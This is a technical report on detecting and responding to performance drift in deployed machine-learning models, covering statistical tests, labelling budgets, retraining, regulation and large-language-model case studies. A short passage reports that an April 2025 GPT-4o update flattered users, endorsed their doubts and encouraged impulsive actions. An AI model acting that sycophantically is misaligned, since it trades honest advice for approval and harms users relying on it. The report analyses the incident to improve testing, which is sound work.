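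Leest and colleagues propose separating faults in the software that prepares the data from changes in the users. The operator monitors the software, reproduces any faults on labelled reference data, and accounts for changes in the users separately. In their experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, this generally improved the estimates. The method can reproduce only the faults that the monitoring records.

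### Disagreement between models

Models that do equally well on old data may give different answers to unfamiliar inputs, as D'Amour and colleagues found with models that differed only in their random seeds. Some detectors use this disagreement as a sign of drift. Detectron trains new models to agree with the original on the training data but disagree with it on the current cases. It is hard to train them to do both if the current cases resemble the training data.

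Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, present a variant called D3M that needs neither retraining nor the training data once the model is in use. It works in three steps:

1. Train a neural network with a range of plausible settings for its last layer, so that the operator can draw many slightly different versions of it.
2. Take many samples of familiar cases. For each sample, record the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the main model.
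3. Do the same with current cases, and raise an alarm if the highest disagreement exceeds, say, 90% of the recorded values.

The researchers tested D3M on three changes that were known to reduce accuracy. These were heart patients from different hospitals, the new CIFAR-10 images that Recht and colleagues collected, and tumour images from an unfamiliar hospital. With 50 current cases and an intended false-alarm rate of 10%, the detectors raised an alarm at these rates:

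| | Heart patients | New CIFAR-10 images | Tumour images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Classifier test | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The new CIFAR-10 images look much like the old ones, but models make more mistakes on them. The first three methods did about as well as chance at detecting this change, while the two disagreement methods detected it in most cases. Neither disagreement method was best on every dataset, and D3M's detection rate on heart patients varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 points over ten runs. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D3M's results are noisier than those of other methods and that it needs careful tuning.

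The researchers also tested D3M on a nearly harmless shift, using a model that predicts whether hospital patients will die within 14 days. The model was trained on records from before 2018 and lost little or no performance in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they instead trained the model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and added more and more patients of other ages to the test data, performance fell and all the methods detected the shift.

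Disagreement between models is still a signal from the inputs. According to *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025), which uses Detectron, this kind of detection assumes that P(y|x) has not changed. If spammers move to plain text, versions of the link filter trained on the old mail will keep flagging links and agreeing with each other.

### Testing whether errors have risen

Testing directly for harm requires at least some correct answers. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, ask the operator to decide in advance how large an increase in the error rate to tolerate. Their test calculates an upper limit for the model's original error rate and a lower limit for its average error rate since release. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than the tolerance. If the increase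 stays within the tolerance, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most a chosen level, such as 5%, however often the operator checks. The test allows for correct answers that arrive late and data that keep drifting.

For the link filter, the upper limit for the error rate after 2,000 test messages is about 8.1%. With a tolerance of 2 points, the test raises an alarm when the lower limit for the new error rate exceeds 10.1%. The spread of links raises the error rate only to 8%, so the test will probably not raise an alarm, although the population stability index gave a warning. The move to plain text raises the error rate to 31%, which the test will detect, but slowly, because it averages errors over the whole period since release. If the move comes after 2,000 stable messages, the average takes about 300 more messages to pass 10.1%, and the lower limit takes longer.

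Podkopaev and Ramdas describe how to avoid this delay by starting a new test at every point in time and raising the alarm as soon as any test does. This makes false alarms possible again over a long enough period. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops a related method whose expected delay is shorter for larger increases in error.

Some researchers have tried to run such tests without labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Amoukou and others that replaces the true errors with estimates from a second model trained to predict them. For the link filter, the second model would learn that the filter misclassifies 10% of messages with links and 5% of the others. After the move to plain text, it would still predict an error rate of 7%.

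*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that combines a small set of true labels with synthetic labels from another model. Suppose the synthetic labels for 10,000 messages give a spam filter an error rate of 8%. People then label a random 200 of these messages and find that the filter is wrong on 31% of them, while the synthetic labels for the same 200 again give 8%. The provider adds the difference of 23 points to the first estimate and gets 31%. If the synthetic labels are accurate, the correction is small and varies little from sample to sample, so the estimate is more precise than one from the 200 messages alone. Poor synthetic labels make the estimate less precise and may delay an alarm, but the method's guarantee on false alarms still holds.

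## Running regular monitoring after deployment

Tests on inputs and predictions can miss a change in the correct answers, so monitoring needs a regular supply of newly labelled cases. The operator also has to decide how large a drop in performance matters, how often to check for one, and who may switch the model off. These decisions are easier to make before release than during a dispute over a bad result.

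### Decisions before release

The programme starts with a record of the model at release. For the link filter, this record includes the versions of the model and the surrounding software, the 2,000 test messages, their labels and the labelling rule. It also includes results such as accuracy (93% ± 1.1 points), recall and the share of legitimate mail flagged, both overall and for each important subgroup. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues also expect the documentation to cover monitoring metrics and alerts, the retraining strategy, and plans for rolling back the model and eventually withdrawing it.

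The test score alone is a poor baseline. The full-scale filter described earlier had an error rate of 7.5% on mail from the test period and 9% on its first day of use. A provider that compared later months only with the test would mistake this initial difference for drift. Labelling a sample from the first week or two of use provides a second baseline.

The reference data should stay the same until the operator deliberately replaces them. If the provider instead compares each month with the month before, it can miss a slow decline. If the filter's accuracy falls by half a percentage point a month, it will be six points lower after a year, but each monthly drop is too small to distinguish from random variation. For a seasonal business, it is also useful to compare each month with the same month of the previous year.

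The acceptance criteria determine which metrics to monitor. If the provider has promised to lose no more than 1% of legitimate mail, it has to track that share, because overall accuracy can stay high even if the share rises. It also has to choose subgroups to monitor separately, such as business accounts or messages in a particular language. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies of monitoring, points out that failures often affect only some kinds of input and do not show up in overall figures.

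Because a sample gives only an estimate of accuracy, a provider with an acceptance criterion of 90% must still decide what measured accuracy should trigger an alarm. With 500 labelled messages, it could raise an alarm only when the sample is good evidence that accuracy is below 90%, which means a measured accuracy below about 87.8%. A filter whose true accuracy had fallen to 88% would then trigger no alarm more than half the time. Or the provider could raise an alarm unless the sample is good evidence that accuracy is still above 90%, which means a measured accuracy above about 92.2%. A filter that still had its original 93% accuracy would then trigger a false alarm about one month in four. The first rule may be acceptable for a spam filter, while the second makes more sense where an unnoticed loss of accuracy could injure people. A third option is to investigate any significant fall from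 the baseline and keep stronger measures, such as restricting use, for accuracy below the criterion.

### How many cases to label

The size of the sample depends on the smallest loss the operator wants to notice. Let p₀ be the accuracy at release and p₁ the lower accuracy. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, which looks only for a fall, the number of cases needed to notice it with 80% probability is about

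n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))/(p₀ − p₁)]².

The 1.645 keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 provides the 80% chance of detection. For a fall from 93% to 90%, the formula gives

n = [(0.420 + 0.252)/0.03]² ≈ 500.

The provider would expect 35 errors among 500 messages and raise an alarm at 45 or more. Smaller losses need far more labels:

| Fall from 93% to | Labelled cases per period |
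|---|---|
| 92% | 4,200 |
| 91% | 1,100 |
| 90% | 500 |
| 88% | 190 |

These figures hold only if the original 93% is exact. If it comes from a test on 2,000 messages, it is also an estimate, so the provider needs about 650 new messages to detect a fall to 90%.

Labelling 500 emails at 30 seconds each takes just over four hours, but labelling 500 patient records takes 125 hours if a doctor has to spend 15 minutes on each. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues suggest sequential testing, in which the tester analyses results as they arrive and stops once the evidence is strong enough. In their example, a test planned for 601 cases can end after about 170 if measured accuracy stays at 98% or more. Like daily monitoring, sequential testing requires a method designed for repeated checks.

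#### Small subgroups

A random sample of 500 cases contains only about 25 from a subgroup that makes up 5% of traffic. With so few, the provider could reliably notice only a large fall in the subgroup's accuracy, from 93% to about 75%. Overall accuracy is little help, because even a 20-point fall in this subgroup lowers it by one point.

To get 500 cases from the subgroup by random sampling, the provider would have to label 10,000 messages. It can label only 1,000 if it chooses 500 at random from within the subgroup and 500 from the rest. The provider must then weight the two results by their share of traffic. If accuracy is 80% in the subgroup and 94% elsewhere, overall accuracy is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.94 = 93.3%. The plain average of the two samples, 87%, would set off a false alarm about the whole system.

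If the provider tests ten subgroups with a Bonferroni correction, it needs about 920 labels in each instead of 500. This is a good reason to choose a few subgroups in advance.

#### How often to check

Participants in NIST's workshops on monitoring asked "What is the right cadence for monitoring?", and Rao and colleagues list the question as unsettled. The answer depends on how much harm a delay does. Suppose the spam filter handles 1,000 messages a day and its accuracy falls from 93% to 90%, which adds 30 mistakes a day. If the provider labels 500 messages at the end of each month, it will notice the fall after about 23 days on average, by which time the filter will have made roughly 675 extra mistakes. Weekly samples of the same size would reduce this to about five days and 160 mistakes, but would require 20,000 more labels a year. The extra labelling isn't worthwhile for a spam filter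 that suffers one such fall a year, but it might be for a model whose mistakes are missed cases of sepsis.

The provider can also spread the same 500 labels over the month, about 17 a day, and add up the errors with a method such as CUSUM. This would detect the jump to a 31% error rate in under a week.

A sensible monitoring programme includes both scheduled checks and checks prompted by events. Scheduled checks catch changes that nobody expected. The team should also take an extra sample straight away after a new software release, the arrival of a new group of customers, a rush of complaints or an alarm from the input statistics. After a new law or guideline, the team should review the labels before calculating a score.

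### What to do after an alarm

Somebody has to receive the alarm and have the authority to act on it. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants were unsure who is responsible for fixing a problem and what the plan is once a monitor finds an anomaly. An operator can avoid this by naming one person to investigate and one to decide, setting a deadline for each, and agreeing in advance what happens to the model until then.

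The same alarm can have very different causes. Leest and colleagues describe a website with a model that predicts which customers will leave. The monitor reports a sudden drop in page visits by younger users, and there are three possible explanations:

- A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily changed the mix of visitors. This is harmless, and the engineer can wait.
- A competitor's flash sale has changed how younger users behave, so the model may need retraining.
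- Someone has changed the format of a database without telling the team, and the model is receiving corrupt or outdated values. The engineer has to repair the data feed.

The statistics on page visits look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, the engineer needs the marketing calendar, market news, the error logs and a record of when each data source was last updated. The second case is less clear-cut than presented, since a flash sale may end before the new model is ready. Retraining on data from the sale could repeat the mistake of the shop that retrained on Cyber Monday's sales.

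It makes sense to check for a broken data feed first, because the check is quick and retraining on corrupt data would build the fault into the new model. The operator can look for missing values, changed units and sudden jumps in volume, then rerun the stored test cases through the complete system. The labels also need checking, in case a new team of labellers has applied a different standard.

If the data and labels are sound, the next task is to find out where the errors are. When newsletters replaced spam in the earlier example, the link filter's error rate rose from 10% to 45% on messages with links but stayed at 5% on the rest. Out of 500 labelled messages, about 200 would have a link, and the filter would be wrong about 90 of them instead of 20. The provider would know within minutes which part of the mail had changed. The choice of remedy then depends on the cause:

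| What the investigation finds | Usual response |
|---|---|
| A fault in the data feed | Repair it and correct the affected decisions |
| A new version of the model or software performs worse | Roll back to the previous version |
| The ranking is sound but the probabilities are too high or too low | Recalibrate |
| The relation between inputs and answers has changed, and enough new labels exist | Retrain, with new inputs if necessary |
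| The loss affects one group of cases | Restrict use, and let people decide those cases |
| No available model meets the acceptance criteria | Retire the model |

Recalibration changes the model's probabilities but keeps its ranking of cases. The hospital in the earlier example expected 30 admissions and had 40, so it can correct the forecast by multiplying each predicted risk by 40/30. It has to estimate only that one number, which takes far fewer new cases than training a new model. But recalibration cannot help if the model now ranks the wrong patients highest.

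Rolling back to the previous version is quick, but it helps only when the operator's own update caused the loss of performance. If the world has changed, that version is probably even further out of date. Restricting use is often the safest first step because it does not require a full diagnosis. The University of Michigan did something similar when it switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, long before anyone could have measured how reliable they were by then.

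### When retraining makes a model worse

Retraining a model after drift can make it worse if there are too few new data. After the move to plain text, the Drift Detection Method would retrain the link filter on about 50 messages, some 20 of them with a link. Spam still makes up 60% of messages with links, so flagging them remains the best rule. But there is a 13% chance that fewer than half of those 20 messages are spam. The new filter would then let through every message with a link, and its accuracy would be 61% instead of 69%. With 1,000 new messages, the chance of this mistake is negligible.

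Adding old data to enlarge the training set can also prevent a retrained model from learning the change. Suppose spam has fallen to 45% of messages with links, so the filter should stop flagging them. The provider adds 2,000 new messages to the 8,000 it used for the original training. In the combined data, spam makes up 81% of messages with links, so the retrained filter keeps the old rule. It would learn the new rule only if old messages made up less than a ninth of those with links. After pure data drift, the old labels are still a good guide, and the provider can keep them.

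#### Labels shaped by the model

A larger sample does not help if the model has influenced its own labels. Suppose the provider saves money by treating each of the filter's decisions as correct unless a user objects. As in the earlier example, users report 30% of missed spam but rescue only 5% of legitimate messages from the spam folder. Spam has again fallen to 45% of messages with links. The filter flags 400 of 1,000 messages, and 220 of those are legitimate. Users rescue 11, so the other 389 are labelled as spam in the new training data. The provider retrains and gets the same filter. If it also tests the filter against these labels, it measures an accuracy of 98%, although the true figure is 75%.

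In medicine, retraining can take treatment away from the patients who benefit from it. In the earlier example, early treatment reduced kidney injuries among 100 flagged patients from 60 to 30. A model retrained on the hospital's records therefore predicts a 30% risk for such patients. If the hospital treats only patients with a predicted risk above 40%, it stops treating this group, and kidney injuries rise back to 60. To avoid this, the developers have to record who received treatment and estimate what would have happened without it. This estimate is difficult to make if the hospital treated nearly everyone at high risk.

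Lending combines both problems, as the earlier examples of refused applicants and risk-based interest rates showed.

#### Retraining by the calendar or after an alarm

Some operators retrain every month or quarter, and others wait for an alarm. The studies described earlier do not show which is better for a given number of labels. The two emergency-department studies compared scheduled retraining with none, while Gama, Medas and colleagues compared models with and without retraining after alarms.

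The sample sizes suggest that scheduled retraining and retraining after an alarm each make up for a weakness of the other. A provider would need 4,200 labels to notice a fall in accuracy from 93% to 92%, so slow drift may never set off an alarm, but scheduled retraining can still correct it. If accuracy suddenly drops from 93% to 69%, a provider that retrains every quarter waits 45 days on average. At 1,000 messages a day, that is nearly 11,000 extra mistakes, most of which an alarm could prevent. The provider can therefore retrain both on a schedule and after a confirmed alarm, and release a new model only if it proves better than the current one.

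### Testing the replacement

A replacement model needs the same tests as the original, run on recent cases with current labels, and a comparison with the model in use. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues describe three ways to make that comparison on operational data.

In a shadow test, the new model receives the same inputs as the current one, but users see only the current model's answers, so the test doesn't put them at risk. It can also save a great deal of labelling. Suppose the old and new spam filters process 10,000 messages and disagree on 500. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements affect the difference in accuracy. The provider labels those 500 and finds the new filter right on 350 and the old one on 150. The new filter is therefore (350 − 150)/10,000 = 2 percentage points more accurate, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points. If the provider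 gave each filter separate messages, it would need more than 20,000 labels per filter for the same precision.

A shadow test cannot show how people respond to the new model, because the model's answers have no effect. For example, spammers do not adapt to a filter that blocks nothing. A bank that tests a new credit model this way also does not learn whether applicants refused by the current model would have repaid.

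In a canary test, the operator releases the new model to a small share of traffic, such as 5% of users, and watches its speed, accuracy and error rate before releasing it more widely. With 1,000 messages a day, a 5% share is only 50 messages, so collecting 500 takes ten days. A canary test is therefore better at catching crashes and severe losses than small differences in accuracy.

An A/B test divides users or cases between the two versions and compares the results statistically. Unlike a shadow test, it measures the effect of real decisions. The division should be random, and both versions should run over the same period. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues describe a city that tests an update to its traffic-routing system by comparing average commute times in consecutive weeks. If a school holiday begins in the second week, traffic will improve whatever the update does. Because one driver's route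 affects other drivers' journeys, the city may not be able to run both versions at once, but it could choose the version for each day at random over several weeks.

The operator should practise returning to the old version before any of these releases. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues call this rollback testing and insist that it happen before deployment. The test may have to cover the data feeds as well as the model, because an old model may not work with inputs in a new format.

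### How operators monitor in practice

Few operators seem to follow such an orderly programme. Leest and colleagues draw on interviews and case studies in which engineers set alarm rules by their own judgement, such as an alert if the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%. Engineers often record these rules only in chat messages or personal notes, so other teams can't reuse them and a successor may not know why a threshold exists. Poorly chosen thresholds also produce so many alerts that people start ignoring them, which is known as alert fatigue.

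The three NIST workshops give a broader view of the obstacles. They took place in April and May 2025. One brought together 33 specialists from federal agencies, another 26 experts from universities, companies and civil society, and the largest had 157 participants. Rao and colleagues sorted the participants' comments, together with excerpts from 87 papers, into gaps, barriers and open questions. Several of these affect every step of the programme described above:

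- Participants lacked good sets of correct answers.
- They did not know how to establish a baseline, or how far performance should fall before someone acts.
- Some losses become visible only after long tracking, which requires extra record-keeping.
- They found drift itself hard to detect, and one asked how to tell when a model "becomes stale".
- User feedback was unreliable, because most people ignore pop-up surveys and those who answer tend to be unhappy.

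Other obstacles are more organisational than statistical. Participants mentioned the cost of monitoring, the shortage of qualified staff, and pressure to release products quickly. Some said suppliers would have no reason to build monitoring until customers asked for it. A company that buys a model may also be unable to see the training data or find out when the supplier has changed the model.

Rao and colleagues' findings are useful evidence about which problems practitioners face, but they do not show how common each problem is. The participants were not a random sample of operators, the quotations come from notes instead of recordings, and the researchers were mainly interested in generative AI. Performance over time was only one of their six subjects, alongside infrastructure, interaction with users, security, legal compliance and wider effects on society.

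The review by Naveed and colleagues covers 100 academic publications and 36 blogs, white papers and similar sources. It finds that methods for monitoring performance and drift are more mature than those for fairness, privacy and other aspects of responsible use. But it also finds that researchers often overlook the difficulties practitioners face, and that automated tools which operators can adapt to their own needs are scarce. These findings are compatible with the less favourable account above, because an operator can have many drift detectors available and still lack the labels, baseline and agreed threshold needed to use them.

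### What laws and supervisors require

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to monitor them after deployment. A provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use them to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include an appropriate level of accuracy. The data may come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources. The provider must also include a monitoring plan in its technical documentation.

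Monitoring has to be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The article sets no sample size, frequency or maximum loss of accuracy, so a provider has to justify its own choices. Banks and other financial institutions that already have comparable monitoring under financial law may build the new duties into it if the level of protection is equivalent.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The new dates, which the National Law Review reported that month, are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under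 EU safety law.

The starting date of Article 72 is less certain because the article is in a different chapter from the main obligations. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, says it has applied to AI in some of those regulated products since 2 August 2026. If that is correct, the duty requires little for now, because providers would be monitoring compliance with requirements that do not yet apply.

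Providers will also have to wait for detailed instructions. The original version of the article, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. The amended article requires only guidance that includes a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the first of the new dates.

#### Medical devices in the United States

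The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new review before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining a diagnostic model may be such a change. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, so that the manufacturer can make them without a new submission. The agency's final guidance for AI-enabled devices, from December 2024, recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

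A plan might allow a company to retrain a model each year on data from more hospitals, as long as recall does not fall below a stated level on an independent test set. It would not usually allow the company to use the model for a different disease. The plan makes it easier for the company to respond to drift it foresaw, but an unexpected change may still require a new review.

In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. Its questions covered the choice of metrics, sources of data after release, ways to detect drift, and what should trigger a response. The request did not impose new requirements.

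#### Banks in the United States

In April 2026, US bank supervisors replaced their 15-year-old guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes two activities that correspond to the two kinds of drift testing. In ongoing monitoring, a bank checks whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. In outcomes analysis, it compares the model's predictions with what happened. If the differences stay above the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model.

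The agencies also want objective experts to challenge a model throughout its life, with enough independence to criticise it and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Independence matters because the team that built a model may be slow to report that it no longer works. The same principles apply to models from outside suppliers, even when the supplier keeps its code and data secret.

The guidance is not binding, and the agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they may still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Each bank decides how often to monitor a model, depending on the model's importance and the availability of new data. One of the agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*,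 2026).

The guidance covers conventional statistical models and most machine learning but excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. So a bank has supervisory guidance for monitoring its credit-risk model but not for the language model that answers its customers. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the agencies have promised a public request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

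## Drift in large language models

A bank's customer assistant has to explain how to block a card, quote the current overdraft fee and perhaps suggest a way out of debt. For most such requests there are many good replies, so a label with a single correct answer no longer works as the standard. The bank can ask instead how likely a reply is to be acceptable. Call this probability A(x, r), where x is the customer's message and r is the reply. If M(r|x) is how often the model gives that reply to that message, the share of acceptable replies is

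sum over all x and r of P(x) × M(r|x) × A(x, r).

Customers determine P(x), and the model's supplier determines M. A depends on the facts and on what the customers need. Because the bank can't know A for every reply, it calculates the measured score from the verdicts of a grader, either a person or another language model, instead of from A.

Suppose the assistant gets 1,000 questions a week: 600 about the bank's app, 300 about fees and 100 about debts. It answers 95%, 90% and 70% of them acceptably, or 91% overall. The bank also keeps a stored test with the same mix of questions and the correct answers from the time of launch. Four things might then happen:

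| | Acceptable replies in use | Score when the bank reruns the stored test |
|---|---|---|
| The bank changes its fees, and only 30% of replies about fees are still right | 73% | 91% |
| Questions about debts rise to 400, with 400 about the app and 200 about fees | 84% | 91% |
| The supplier updates the model, and only 40% of replies about debts are acceptable | 88% | 88% |
| A new grader rejects one in ten acceptable replies | 91% | 82% |

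Only the new fees are concept drift in the strict sense, because the same question now has a different correct answer. The increase in questions about debts is data drift. The supplier's update changes M, and the new grader changes only the measurement. The stored test misses the two largest losses and, in the last row, shows a loss that no customer experiences.

A single value of A can also hide disagreement between users. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first comment on a faulty ChatGPT update, OpenAI noted that 500 million people used the product each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference". If 60% of the people who send a certain message want a blunt reply, A is 0.6 for that reply. This figure can change with the mix of people even if nobody's wishes have changed, as with the spam filter that did not receive the account type.

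### Outdated knowledge

A model trained on text from early 2024 will have learned that Rishi Sunak is the British prime minister. On 5 July 2024 the correct answer to "Who is the British prime minister?" became Keir Starmer, so P(y|x) for this question changed in a day. A question about something that did not exist when the developer collected the training text is an example of data drift, because it is a new kind of input.

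Putting the date in a language model's prompt helps less than giving a forecasting model the month. "Who was prime minister on 1 June 2024?" always has the same answer, so the relation between dated questions and their answers is stable. But the training text contains nothing about dates after it was collected, so the model can use today's date only to output a warning that its information may be out of date.

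Supplying the facts works better. If the bank includes its current price list with every question, the assistant's task is to find the fee in the list, and that task stays the same when the fee changes. The bank still has to keep the list up to date. It also has to correct the expected answers in its stored test, or the test will mark the assistant wrong for quoting the new fee, just as the outdated labels penalised the corrected hypertension model.

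### New uses

People also ask for different things as they get used to a model. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier, but it gave no figures.

Old conversations give a rough idea of how much the use of language models has changed. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, recorded with the consent of people who got free access to ChatGPT's models in return. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that about 67% of the conversations in their sample had at most two messages from the user, and 3% were only a greeting. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, by 2026 people were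 also giving models work such as inspecting and editing a software project, which can involve hundreds of calls to other programs.

A test set drawn from the older conversations would contain too little work of this kind for importance weighting to correct the mix.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of changes made by a supplier. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. Those models are now long out of date, but the argument over the study is still useful. The first version of the study tested whether the models could tell if each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described as a complete reversal.

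In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. When they also tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. Either version would score about 50% on an equal mix of the two, so the apparent collapse in accuracy was mostly a change in the model's default answer.

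Their wider objection is that a model's behaviour can change without any loss of capability. A capability is something a model can do given a suitable prompt, while its behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Models acquire their capabilities in pre-training, which developers do not repeat and which takes months for the largest models. Later fine-tuning is much cheaper, so developers do it regularly, and it can bring out capabilities or suppress them. One would therefore expect a model's behaviour to vary much more than its capabilities.

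Chen and colleagues later revised the test to include 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The 84.0% does not show that the March version could tell whether a difficult number was prime, because most of the composites were easy to identify. Chen and colleagues drew them at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 82% of composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A program that checked only these three divisors and otherwise guessed "prime" would score about 91%. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with factors below 30 for this reason.

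GPT-4 also changed how it responded to the instruction to reason step by step. The June version skipped the steps and just gave an answer, so the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without the instruction, the two versions differed in accuracy by only about 9 points instead of 33. Most of the loss therefore accompanied the missing steps, which supports the view that behaviour had changed. This does not prove that the June version could still carry out the steps, because the researchers did not try other ways of asking for them.

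Code generation shows the distinction more clearly. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 programming problems and asked for the code only. The share of GPT-4's replies that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, the June version passed 70% of the problems, compared with 52% for the earlier version. Because there were only 50 problems, this is borderline evidence that the model got better at programming. The formatting change would still break any software that ran the replies directly.

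Narayanan and Kapoor accept that changed behaviour can harm users as much as lost capability, because their carefully developed prompts stop working. OpenAI offered fixed snapshots of its models, but kept each one available for only a few months. Willison (2023), a software developer, doubted that GPT-4 had become worse and suspected that people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. He still asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months without documentation.

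None of this was concept drift, since a number that was prime in March was still prime in June.

### Updates and faults that testing missed

#### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations (tests on stored prompts) of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, along with safety tests that focused on malicious users. Experts also tried the model by hand, and a small share of users received it in an A/B test. The offline results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. Some experts said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

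After release, the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised the problem after two days of watching early use and feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The company had no test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of honest or sound advice. Its early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check. One of them rewarded replies that users gave a thumbs-up. The A/B test also measured approval, using thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, so it was likely to favour the behaviour that the new reward had encouraged. A larger A/B test would have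 measured approval more precisely, but it still would not have measured the quality of the advice.

OpenAI afterwards added tests for sycophancy, planned trials with volunteers, and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B results were good. The fault was in the model, but people's growing use of it for personal advice probably made the fault more harmful, since flattery does less damage in feedback on a poem than in advice about leaving a partner.

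#### Three faults in the software serving Claude

In the summer of 2025 users complained that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the model:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.
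- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally produced Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts, or obvious errors in code.
- A change to the code that selects each next word exposed an error in a compiler, the program that translates code for the hardware. The most probable word sometimes disappeared from the choices. The company confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

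The company's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary releases missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began complaining in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation, and it did not start investigating until late August. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. The complaints also seemed to contradict one another because the faults affected different systems at different rates.

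The first fault was hard to find by testing. Suppose that 93% of answers are normally acceptable, and that sending a request to the wrong server lowers this by 50 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the overall share of acceptable answers falls by 0.4 points, and by the earlier formula a tester needs about 26,000 questions for an 80% chance of noticing the drop. If 16% are affected, about 80 questions are enough, but the tester has to ask them during the hour when the rate is that high. Individual users had a much better chance of noticing. About 30% of those who used the programming tool Claude Code during the period had at least one request sent to the wrong server, and their later requests were likely to go there too.

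Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the other changes and added a check for unexpected characters. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and decided to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. Running the same questions on a correctly configured test server would not have revealed the problems.

#### Three changes to Claude Code

Similar complaints followed in the spring of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". In April, the company identified three changes to its products as the cause, in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*:

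| Change | Effect on users | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waiting times | Less capable answers | 4 March – 7 April |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour, which a fault repeated at every later step | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | 26 March – 10 April |
| An instruction to write shorter replies | Worse code | 16 – 20 April |

The first was more a misjudgement of what users wanted than a failure of testing. Internal tests had shown slightly lower performance and much shorter waiting times, which the company thought was a good trade but users did not.

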